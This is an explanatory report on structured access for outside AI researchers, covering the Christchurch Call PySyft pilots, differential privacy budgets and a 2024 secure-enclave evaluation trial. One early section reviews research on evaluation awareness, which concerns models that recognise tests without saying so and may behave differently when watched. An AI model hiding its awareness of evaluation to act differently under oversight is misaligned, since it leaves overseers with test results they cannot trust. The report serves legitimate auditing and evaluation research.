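# Structured-access pilots for outside AI researchers: the safeguards used and the research they allowed

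## What outside researchers ask to see, and what each side wants kept secret

Structured access lets outsiders use or study an AI system through a controlled channel without getting a copy of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of the most capable language models keep those models on their own servers and sell access to them. Academics, government institutes and specialist testing firms want more access than paying customers get, because otherwise the public would have to rely mostly on the companies' own claims about what the models can do and how they might fail.

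Since 2022, several organisations have tried ways of giving outside researchers this kind of access. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran pilots in which outsiders studied company data, and later company models, without seeing either. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs researchers' experiments on open models too large for most universities' computers. Some developers also let government institutes and contracted evaluators test models before release.

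### What there is to see

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that uses them. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns input text into output text. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough hardware can run the model, alter it or pass it on.

The software splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and sends them through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the results of the one before. The intermediate numbers, called activations, differ from prompt to prompt. The last layer gives a score to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats. Training uses gradients, which give the direction and rate at which a small change to each weight would change a chosen measure of error. Researchers also compute gradients for other purposes, such as searching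 for an input that makes the model misbehave.

Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them read and change the model's weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) described many degrees of grey-box access between the two and coined two further terms. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any analysis on a model's internals remotely, but not copy the parameters. "Outside-the-box" access covers the model's training data, source code and documentation, and the developer's own test results.

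### A question that outputs leave open

A tester may want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, the results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. The tester can search the outputs for remarks about being tested, but finding none doesn't show whether the model recognised the test.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside. They took six models whose weights anyone can download, and 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At a given layer they recorded the activations *a* at each prompt's last token, subtracted, and averaged over the pairs:

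$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(\text{user}_i) - a(\text{evaluator}_i)\right)$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction, with a low score meaning a test-like prompt. On a mixture of real chats and questions from an honesty benchmark, the score separated the two in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. (AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random chat above a random test question; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The outputs showed almost no sign of test awareness. A second language model graded them for it and gave at least 93.9% of each model's answers a zero. More test-like activations also had little tendency to go with higher grades, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model.

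The result is modest. A probe that scores 0.7 misclassifies many prompts, several layers did worse than chance, and benchmark questions differ from real chats in style as well as in purpose. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten such probes reached a median of only 0.661 across four benchmarks. It is also unclear whether the signal affects behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a strong signal in the activations, but injecting the same direction at a single layer barely changed behaviour in three models. When Heidari and colleagues steered activations along their direction, however, the average grade rose by roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 3.

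So reading activations does not yet work as a lie detector. But the measurement can't be run without activations, and most outsiders can't access those of commercial models. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy think tank IAPS, relays UK AI Security Institute figures for Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, so someone who only counted remarks in transcripts would have found the lower figure.

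### Where the idea came from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed controlled access as a way to deploy AI safely. AI developers were then debating which models and code to publish, a question Shevlane thought too narrow. A model is both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool they can use, so a developer can let people use it in certain ways while keeping the information private. Publishing the model but holding back part of the information tends to work badly. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't run the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full access.

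Shevlane's scheme needed two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round those limits by retraining the model or building another like it. The controls were mainly meant to guard against customers with bad intentions. Shevlane mentioned research more or less as an aside, suggesting that developers could let academics run interpretability tests (studies of how a model works internally) without giving them a copy of the model. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial users.

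How deep, though? Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, went through published safety research and interviewed researchers to find out. They sorted the requests into five groups:

- sampling, which means sending prompts and reading answers, perhaps with the probabilities behind them
- fine-tuning
- inspecting internals
- modifying internals
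- background information, such as what the training data contained

People who measured what models can do mostly needed only to sample from them, while interpretability researchers needed to inspect and modify them. Some researchers had dropped projects because the behaviour they wanted to study appeared only in the largest models, which they could not access.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API", an interface for trusted outsiders. It would show the scores behind each token, keep old model versions available, allow fine-tuning, and offer families of related models with more information about each. They did not include reading activations among the core features, but expected it to matter more if interpretability methods matured.

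Casper and colleagues argued the point more strongly a few months later. They noted that queries can reveal a failure but can't prove there are none, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Their example is sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with access to the model's activations can check whether any classifier could tell from them that the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If none could, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the model won't pander to the user's politics. White-box auditors can also use gradients to find attacks that a blind search would miss, and fine-tune a model to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. They can also test a model separately from its input and output filters, which a black-box auditor can't tell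 apart from the model itself.

The blogger mathbabe, who does black-box audits for a living, disagreed with this in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), attributing the paper to academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is also more favourable to black-box audits, because their results reflect how a system behaves in practice, the method works whatever the system's internals, and it carries fewer risks than stronger access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. That depends largely on the question the auditor is trying to answer. An auditor can tell directly from the outputs whether a hiring tool turns down women more often than men, but outputs are a poor guide to rare failures that no tester has thought to provoke, or to the test-awareness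 problem above, and those are the cases that worry people who study the largest models.

In practice the deeper forms of access remain uncommon. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often still get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added. They proposed three access levels:

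| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box, such as token probabilities, some activations, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box, including gradients and full activations | Comprehensive |

The levels are meant to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which developers are asked to give under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice but which the Code does not define. Researchers do not yet use the labels consistently. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues list it only under white-box and de facto white-box access. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's claim to have given "grey-box access" unless they can also see the list of permissions.

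### Who fears whom

The developer's first fear is that a researcher, or someone who steals a researcher's login, will take the model's weights. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Developers also guard the architecture (the model's size and internal layout) and the inference code, which runs the model.

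A developer can be harmed even if its model's weights stay secret. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions. Even black-box access, the safest kind for the developer, carries some risk, because a competitor can collect plain outputs in bulk and train an imitation on them, a practice known as distillation. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this.

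Evaluators want to keep their test questions secret from the developer, because a test is useful only if the model hasn't trained on the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a contaminated model to a student who saw the exam paper beforehand. An evaluator who tests through a company's ordinary interface sends it every prompt in readable form, and those prompts can end up in a later training set even if nobody intends it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. The usual safeguard is a contract, often with a promise to keep no logs, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to keep that promise. The developer could instead send the model's weights to the evaluator, but *Double Blind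 Evals* reports no known case of this being done with a frontier model to protect a benchmark. Some evaluators also want to keep their code and methods secret, and a government's questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves.

User records raise a different problem because they can expose individuals. To learn what a video site's algorithm promotes, a researcher needs records of what the site showed people. Both the users and the platform that holds their data fear the researcher.

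Developers and evaluators both want dangerous outputs kept secret. Before release, an evaluator may test a version of the model that lacks the usual refusals and obtain transcripts that describe a pathogen or a way past the safety filters. Keeping these transcripts secret limits what the evaluator can publish, however much access it had.

Apart from secrecy, an evaluator needs to know that the model under test is the one on sale. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, mention that an owner might swap in another model for the audit or delete awkward records, and list checks against this among OpenMined's future features.

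### Where a control can act

A leakage control is any technical, contractual or procedural measure that limits what secret information leaves an access arrangement. It can apply to the inputs, the computation or the outputs.

Input controls limit who may connect and what they may submit. A company can vet the researcher, or have an employee read the researcher's code before it runs. PySyft, OpenMined's software for running approved code on assets the researcher cannot see, relies on this kind of code review. The owner supplies mock data, an invented sample in the same format, so that researchers can write their code without seeing the real data.

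Runtime controls restrict what the code can do while it runs. An allow-list limits the code to named operations, so even a part hidden from the other party cannot send anything over the network. A secure enclave encrypts data in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The National Deep Inference Fabric accepts a list of operations to perform on a model's internals and runs them on its own servers.

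Output controls restrict the results a researcher receives. The researcher may get only totals or averages, with random noise added to hide individual people's records, a method called differential privacy. An egress limit caps how much anyone can download.

A gap at one point can undo the care taken at another. An enclave releases whatever the approved code produces, including any secret that the person who approved the code missed. Secrets are not always obvious. Casper and colleagues point out that a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, while the product of weights and activations, which looks more innocent, might let someone reconstruct the parameters. Whoever reviews the outputs therefore has to understand the mathematics. Non-disclosure agreements cover all three points, but they can only deter leaks by penalizing the person responsible and cannot block them.

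The arrangements put these controls to use for different secrets:

| Arrangement | Secret it mainly protected | Kept from |
|---|---|---|
| Christchurch Call pilots with social media platforms | Platform data about users and recommendations | Outside researchers |
| 2024 enclave trial by Anthropic and the UK institute | Weights and test questions, with public stand-ins for both | Each other |
| 2026 enclave tests of a Gemini model | Weights and inference code; test prompts | Evaluators; Google |
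| National Deep Inference Fabric | No secret weights, since the models are open; protection for closed models was a plan | – |
| Access by agreement before release | Weights and internals of the unreleased model; dangerous findings | Evaluators; the public |

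## Approved code run on company data: the Christchurch Call pilots

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. According to an OpenMined case study on the UK government's website, a New Zealand government report found that material he saw online had helped radicalise him. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, responded with the Christchurch Call, a voluntary agreement between governments and internet companies to get rid of terrorist content online. Its members also promised to review whether the companies' algorithms were steering users towards such content.

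These algorithms are recommender systems, which pick the posts or videos each user sees. Outsiders know little about their effects because most of the evidence is in company records. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) concluded that the best methods for studying those effects were the ones companies already used internally. They wanted companies to apply these methods to questions of public interest, starting with terrorist content, and spent a year looking for a company that would try it.

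In September 2022 Ardern announced a pilot of this kind, the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter backed it, but Facebook and Google did not, according to *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022) by the public broadcaster RNZ. OpenMined was to build the software in about nine months, at a cost of roughly US$1.5 million. New Zealand and Microsoft were to pay, and OpenMined said Microsoft had pledged $500,000.

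### What became of the Twitter work

Twitter already had a project with OpenMined. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* credits Twitter's machine-learning ethics team with driving it. Twitter had begun to publish some of its internal research, but admitted in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* that it had found sensitive data hard to share. OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics* explains that the plan was for outsiders to reproduce and check Twitter's internal findings without seeing the data behind them.

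Elon Musk took over Twitter a few weeks after Ardern's announcement. The Conversation's *Elon Musk's Twitter takeover has disrupted the Christchurch Call* reported that he fired people from the ethics team and Vijaya Gadde, the legal chief who had welcomed the initiative on Twitter's behalf. Islam Channel's *Twitter failed to detect upload of Christchurch terror clips* reported that Markus Luczak-Roesch, an information systems academic in Wellington, said Twitter had laid off the entire team New Zealand was planning to work with. It also reported Ardern's statement that Twitter had told her government its view of the Christchurch Call was unchanged.

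Beers and Toner still count Twitter among the first-phase collaborations. But OpenMined's case study lists deployments at only two platforms, the French video site Dailymotion and the professional network LinkedIn, and its later summary of the results includes none from Twitter. The Twitter part seems to have ended without a published outside study.

LinkedIn was closer to the initiative than Twitter would have been. Microsoft has owned LinkedIn since 2016 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2023), so one of the initiative's two funders also owned one of the two platforms under study.

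### From question to answer

OpenMined published a worked example of an audit with PySyft in 2023, OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, using a log of answers from GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model. It goes roughly like this:

1. The company starts a PySyft server on its own machines and loads two versions of the log. One is real, and the other is mock data that matches it in size, columns and data types.
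2. The researcher opens an account, reads the description of the dataset and downloads the mock version.
3. The researcher writes Python code and tries it on the mock data. In the example, the code runs a hate-speech classifier over the answers. The scores mean nothing at this stage, but the researcher finds out whether the code works.
4. The researcher ties the code to one named dataset and submits it, with a description of the project.
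5. An employee of the company reads the code and tests it on the mock data, then approves it, refuses it or asks for changes.
6. The approved code runs on the real log, and the researcher downloads the result. The log itself stays on the company's server.

Dailymotion and the outside researchers followed the same pattern. The researchers also had to explain in writing how their code would answer their question.

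In the tutorial, a company employee runs the code on the real data and sees the answer before releasing it to the researcher. This gives the company a last chance to catch a leak, but it also lets the company withhold an embarrassing answer. None of the accounts of the pilots makes clear whether Dailymotion and LinkedIn worked this way.

Reading someone else's code for leaks is slow, because a function that appears to compute an average might also write raw records to a file or hide them in the digits of its output. OpenMined described a range of possible checks in meeting notes from Google's machine-learning software project, TensorFlow (2022). They ranged from an employee approving each request by hand to software that scans the code for file operations and limits how much the results can reveal about individuals. The pilots' software offered both manual and automatic ways to protect individuals,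 with the manual ones intended for companies new to the technology.

Mock data doesn't reproduce the real log's missing entries, duplicates or badly labelled videos, so code that runs perfectly on it can produce nonsense on the real log, and a researcher who can't look at the rows may not notice. The pilots partly addressed this by having the first of the four outside researchers collect descriptive statistics from both platforms, which gave the others some facts to plan their projects around.

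### Noise and the privacy budget

Even totals can reveal information about one person. Suppose a researcher asks how many LinkedIn members saw a certain post, and then how many members outside one village saw it. If only one member lives in that village, the difference between the two totals shows whether that person saw the post. A reviewer could easily approve both queries because neither looks suspicious.

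Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to each answer. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's record. A randomised query *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers *S*,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy the answer can cost. When it is small, any given answer is almost as likely without the person's record as with it, so the answer reveals little about that person.

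Here is how it works for a count. A researcher asks how many users in a log saw a certain video, and the true number is 1,000. Adding or removing one user changes the count by at most 1, so the query has a sensitivity, written Δ, of 1. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale *b* is the sensitivity divided by epsilon. With ε = 0.5,

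$$b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{0.5} = 2$$

The noise then averages 2, ignoring its sign, and is smaller than 6 95% of the time. The researcher will usually get an answer between 994 and 1,006, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. If the true count had been 3, the same noise would have made the answer almost useless. Differential privacy therefore suits broad questions much better than questions about things that only a handful of people saw.

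*e* to the power 0.5 is about 1.65, so an observer who first thought there was a 50% chance that a particular person was in the log could be at most 62% sure after seeing the answer.

The trouble comes with repetition, because the epsilons add up. A researcher who asked the same question 100 times could average away nearly all the noise and usually recover the exact count. The total epsilon would then be 50, which is no protection at all. Different questions about the same people also add up, as the village example suggests. For queries at ε = 0.5 each, the observer's certainty could rise like this:

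| Number of queries | Total ε | Highest certainty for an observer who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 99% |

The data owner therefore sets a privacy budget, a maximum for the total ε. A budget of 2 allows four queries at ε = 0.5, or eight at ε = 0.25 with twice as much noise in each. Once the researcher has used it up, the software blocks further queries. Exploratory queries count toward the same budget, so a researcher who uses half of it to find out what the data look like has only half left for the study.

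In the pilots, LinkedIn required researchers to write their queries with OpenDP, an open-source library of differential privacy tools, and LinkedIn's data managers set each privacy budget. OpenDP's short post about this arrangement doesn't give a value for epsilon, the size of the budget, and neither do OpenMined's case study and summary of the results. The omission matters because a company could describe its results as differentially private with a budget of 1, which would give strong protection, or a budget of 50, which would give almost none.

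It is also unclear whether the guarantee covered single sessions or all of a member's sessions. Each row of the LinkedIn dataset represented one session, so a member who opened the site 30 times could account for 30 rows. If the noise has to hide only one row, the sensitivity of a count is 1, as in the example. If it has to hide all 30 of that member's rows, the sensitivity is 30, and the noise scale at ε = 0.5 rises from 2 to 60. LinkedIn has used both kinds of guarantee in other products. *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn's Labor Market Insights at Scale* (2020) describes a system that protects single events, while *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* describes one that protects whole users.

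Adding noise to the counts isn't always enough either. *A Members First Approach* points out that an item's presence in a list of results can reveal information, however noisy the count beside it. If a table of employers includes a firm with one employee, that employee must be in the data.

Differential privacy does not protect the company's own secrets. It hides whether one person is in the log, but the results can still reveal facts about the business as a whole, because those barely change when one person is removed. If LinkedIn didn't want a competitor to learn which industries its algorithm favours, only the employee reading the code could prevent it. The owner's right to refuse was therefore part of the security design, though a company might also use it for other reasons.

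### What the researchers found

The first phase ended on 11 November 2023. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia published the technical report in 2024, and OpenMined summarised it in *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*.

The researchers asked whether Dailymotion's algorithms gave extra exposure to suggestive videos. The platform's dataset linked each video's ID, title and tags to a measure of how heavily the algorithms had recommended it. The researchers compared this measure with a suggestiveness score for each video and found that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

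That result is good for Dailymotion, but it has limits. Beers and Toner, who describe the study, give no effect size, and the finding is only as reliable as the suggestiveness scores. An average over videos could also hide the sort of pattern that worries people concerned about radicalisation. If the algorithm sent many suggestive videos to a small group of users and hardly any to everyone else, the overall exposure of those videos might still look normal.

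LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows of data on public posts. Each row recorded the post that the algorithm had ranked first in one user's feed in one session. The researchers used the data to study how LinkedIn's algorithm distributed job postings across industries. OpenMined lists this study without giving its result, so the listing is mainly evidence that LinkedIn would allow such research. Because the data included only the top post from each session, researchers couldn't see which posts the algorithm had ranked lower. If few farming jobs reached the top, for example, the algorithm might have ranked them low, or farms might have posted few jobs.

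On Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of the recommendations, so a video in that group got on average 27 times as many recommendations as a video outside it. OpenMined reports that LinkedIn's algorithm spread content more evenly.

These results don't show how much either algorithm concentrates attention. Audiences gather around a few hits even without a recommender, and a log of what users saw can't separate the algorithm's effect from theirs. Researchers would need an experiment for that, such as showing some users a feed in random order. The comparison between the two sites is also weak. LinkedIn's rows cover only the first post in each session, so some of the gap may come from what each company chose to record. A professional network's feed is also a different product from a video site's suggestions.

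The initiative was created to address terrorist and extremist content, though none of the studies in OpenMined's summary dealt with it. That was perhaps sensible for a first test of the software, but it leaves open whether a company would approve a question whose answer might link its product to a terrorist attack.

### What stayed out of reach

The researchers studied logs of what the recommenders had done but could not operate the recommenders themselves. They couldn't invent a user with certain interests and see what the algorithm recommended, or change one detail of a video and see whether its ranking changed. In that respect they had less than ordinary black-box access, which lets a tester choose the inputs. PySyft's design allows more access than these pilots gave, since a company can connect the server to its internal systems and let researchers call them remotely.

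OpenMined has a decent argument for starting with logs. Testing a model with made-up inputs requires guesses about how people will use it, whereas a log records what happened to them. A log is probably the better source for a question like the one about suggestive videos, but a poor one for anything that hasn't happened yet or that happens after the user closes the app. OpenMined concedes the second point and wants future audits to include other organisations' data on users' welfare.

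The companies also decided which data to load, and the researchers had to trust that the data were genuine. OpenMined acknowledges this in its tutorial, which describes five versions of the system. The simplest, which the Dailymotion study used, relies on the company being honest about what it offers for audit. A researcher who never sees any rows would have little chance of noticing missing ones. The versions with checks against tampering were still proposals.

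The pilots support the claim that a company worried about its users' privacy can now answer many statistical questions without handing over the data. That claim is useful, but narrower than OpenMined's conclusion in its case study that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight of AI systems. The pilots don't support that conclusion, since they involved two willing companies that let four researchers query selected logs. OpenMined also warns in the case study that PySyft wasn't yet ready for private data without its help.

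The evidence also comes mostly from people close to the project. Bandy, one of the report's four authors, contributed to OpenMined, which interviewed him about the work (OpenMined, 2023), and he co-wrote the PySyft tutorial with many others. People who helped to build a method have an interest in its success, though this is no reason to doubt the numbers. Beers and Toner, who work at Georgetown University, also judge the Dailymotion pilot a success, but their account is short and covers only that study.

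### Legal liability and the owner's veto

Researchers who want company data usually have to sign an agreement, and they may have to travel to a secure facility or work in a "clean room" that deletes the data and code after a fixed period. They can also be legally responsible if anything leaks. OpenMined claims the pilots removed this liability because the researchers never directly saw the data.

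This is largely convincing for data protection, because researchers can't lose user records that were never on their laptops. Beers and Toner say more cautiously that the arrangement avoided the need for extensive legal review, which made the process much less onerous for both sides. But a company might still object to how a researcher describes the results in public, or claim that a published figure was confidential. Beers and Toner want a legal safe harbour to protect AI auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions. Much of that worry concerns auditors who work without the company's permission, and PySyft doesn't help them.

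A deeper problem is that researchers needed permission for their questions. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to early 2025, the owner could approve or deny each one. This undermines independence even if the company never refuses anything. Researchers who know that Dailymotion's staff will read their proposal have a reason to pick a question the staff will like, and readers of the finished report can't tell which questions were avoided. The accounts of the pilots mention no refusals, which could mean that the companies were willing to approve a wide range of questions or that researchers proposed only those they expected to be accepted.

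The veto can still be defended, because without it Dailymotion and LinkedIn would probably not have taken part, and the researchers would have had no data. It also gives companies less control than they often have. Under its ordinary programme, LinkedIn shares datasets it has already aggregated and anonymised, whereas in the pilots the researchers wrote their own analyses and ran them on individual rows. If a company refused a specific piece of code, the researcher could in principle publish that code.

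But a veto suits the companies that have least to hide. Facebook and Google stayed out in 2022. A year later, *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* (Witton, 2023) reported that Macron was criticising Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, for missing a Christchurch Call meeting. Evan Henshaw-Plath, a software entrepreneur from Twitter's early days, had told New Zealand's public radio just after the launch that only regulation would change how these corporations behave (RNZ, 2022).

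Beers and Toner reach a similar view and suggest legislation as a backstop. Their example is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill US senators announced in 2021. It would require social media companies to open internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted, so the companies would no longer decide whether a question was worth asking.

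This would solve many of the problems, but not all. Somebody would still have to check each piece of code for leaks, and if the company kept that job, it could reject an unwelcome study on privacy grounds. A neutral reviewer, or software that enforces a fixed privacy budget, could do the checking instead. The company would also still load the data, so a legal duty to answer would need to include a way to check that the answer came from the real log.

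The initiative has not moved on to any of this. In the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025), OpenMined still described a global research network as something participants would like to build in future phases. Paul Ash, who runs the foundation that now looks after the Call, reviewed the Call's achievements in *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* (October 2026). He picked out a protocol for responding to attacks and a forthcoming safety benchmark for AI systems, and did not mention the recommender pilots. OpenMined applied the same routine of mock data and code review to language models. Its *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes an outside evaluator using the routine to analyse a developer's private training data.

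## Running a test inside a hardware enclave: the 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute

In the Christchurch Call pilots, only the companies had secrets to protect, so Dailymotion could run a researcher's code on its own server, where its staff could see everything the researcher had brought. In a test of a language model, the developer usually needs to keep its weights secret and the evaluator its questions, but whichever side runs the test on its own computers can see the other's secret.

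In 2024 OpenMined tried a way round this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They ran a test in a secure enclave, so that in principle both sides could send their secrets to a machine that neither could look into.

### From the chip upward

On an ordinary rented server, the cloud company controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The company can use it to read the memory of every virtual machine, and a customer has to trust the company about which program is running. Trask and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* how enclaves address both problems, starting with the chip.

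The manufacturer burns a different set of secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and signs messages with it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. All the later steps depend on those numbers staying secret.

Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key, which it uses to encrypt data going out to memory and decrypt data coming back. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. A technician who pulled out a memory module would find only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything that goes to disk.

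The enclave keeps the operator out, but it doesn't stop the program inside from leaking the data, so both parties need to know what that program is before they send anything. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character changes the hash. The full set of hashes is called the measurement.

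The chip puts the measurement into an attestation report and signs it. A party with a secret to send first supplies a random number, called a nonce, and then checks three things:

1. The signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate.
2. The report contains the nonce, so it can't be an old report that someone saved.
3. Every hash matches the value the party expected.

The party sends its model or its questions only after this. The connection uses a key that the enclave created at start-up and included in the report.

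The third check is only useful if the party knows what the expected hash stands for. Comparing hashes can confirm that two files are identical, but not what they do. Trask and colleagues propose publishing the source code and building it so that everyone who repeats the build gets exactly the same file. Anyone can then read the code, rebuild it and compare the hashes. The code must also prevent anyone from changing the program after the check. If it included an ordinary remote login service, an administrator could pass the check with the published code, then log in and alter the program. Enclaves therefore run a stripped-down operating system with remote login, keyboard and screen turned off.

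### Adding a graphics processor

Large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. This mode also requires an enclave on the server's main processor, such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, each of which protects a whole virtual machine.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes NVIDIA's design. NVIDIA burns an identity key into each GPU and destroys its own copies. The virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU and checks it before sending any data. The two then exchange data through memory that the host can read, so each side encrypts everything it puts there.

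The data are not encrypted inside the GPU. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, explain that the GPU's memory sits in the same package as the processor, and that NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the package and probe the wiring. A firewall, rather than encryption, keeps the host out. The researchers tested the firewall by reading every address through which a host normally controls the GPU, about 4.2 million. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the addresses returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what those addresses are for.

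Gu and colleagues also found that messages between the virtual machine and the GPU had unencrypted headers, and that larger transfers took noticeably longer than small ones. A host could use these leaks to infer what kind of operation was running and how much data it moved. The leaks don't directly expose prompts or weights, but a developer might still object because the pattern of operations could hint at how its model works.

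### Who still has to be trusted

Nobody outside AMD and NVIDIA can fully inspect the lowest-level firmware, so both parties have to trust the chip makers. An evaluator can at least reject a chip whose firmware is out of date, because the signed report includes the version. The parties also have to trust whoever checks the reports on their behalf. NVIDIA and Microsoft checked them in the 2024 trial, though in principle anyone could.

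It is disputed whether the cloud provider could break the protection alone. Trask and colleagues argue that it would have to collude with the chip maker. If so, an evaluator would need to believe only that Microsoft and AMD were unlikely to conspire against it. The attacks described below suggest that a provider could sometimes break the protection without the chip maker's help.

Then there is the software loaded into the enclave, including the test itself. Encryption does nothing about a secret contained in an output that both parties have approved. Suppose the approved code asks a model five questions and returns the number of correct answers. The result can take only six values, so it carries at most

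$$\log_2 6 \approx 2.6 \text{ bits}$$

of information, which is less than a single weight takes up. Now suppose the code returns the score for every possible next token. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so each position in the text would yield 50,257 numbers, which could help the researcher work out the model's internal dimensions. The enclave would protect both results from the cloud company and deliver both to the researcher.

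The evaluator has a similar problem. If the code sends the developer a file of answers, and each answer repeats the question, the developer learns the questions.

### The trial, step by step

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, published by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in November 2024, describes the trial. It used GPT-2 in place of a private Anthropic model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a collection of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's private data. Anyone could already download both, so the trial protected no real secret.

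Anthropic and the institute each set up a PySyft server and loaded their stand-in, along with a mock version. A third copy of PySyft ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, on a machine with an AMD processor in SEV-SNP mode and an NVIDIA H100. To connect the three, the organisations had to change their firewall settings and approve each other's connections. The test then went as follows:

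1. A researcher looked at the mock model and mock questions to see what format they had.
2. The researcher wrote the test in Python and submitted it, together with rules about what could go in, how the code could run and who would get the results.
3. Anthropic and the institute each reviewed the code and the rules. They could also check the enclave's attestation report and a shared log of every action so far. Both then approved and signed the code.
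4. The researcher started the run. PySyft tied the enclave to this one project, brought in the model and the questions over encrypted connections, and ran the code.
5. The result went to the researcher and nobody else.
6. The enclave shut down and erased what was left.

The review resembled the one Dailymotion used, except that two organisations had to agree. This time the researcher could also choose the inputs. That matters for a language model because a log of other people's chats is unlikely to contain the dangerous biology questions a government wants to ask.

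Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, as Beers and Toner point out, so the arrangement would have hidden only the questions. In a real test, the code could reveal sensitive information. If it searched the answers for the name of a particular pathogen, for example, Anthropic would learn which pathogen worried the government. If the institute noticed this problem, it could avoid it by moving the list of names into the hidden data file.

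### Twenty-eight minutes or two hours

Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and questions into the enclave, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4%. People spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing on what to run.

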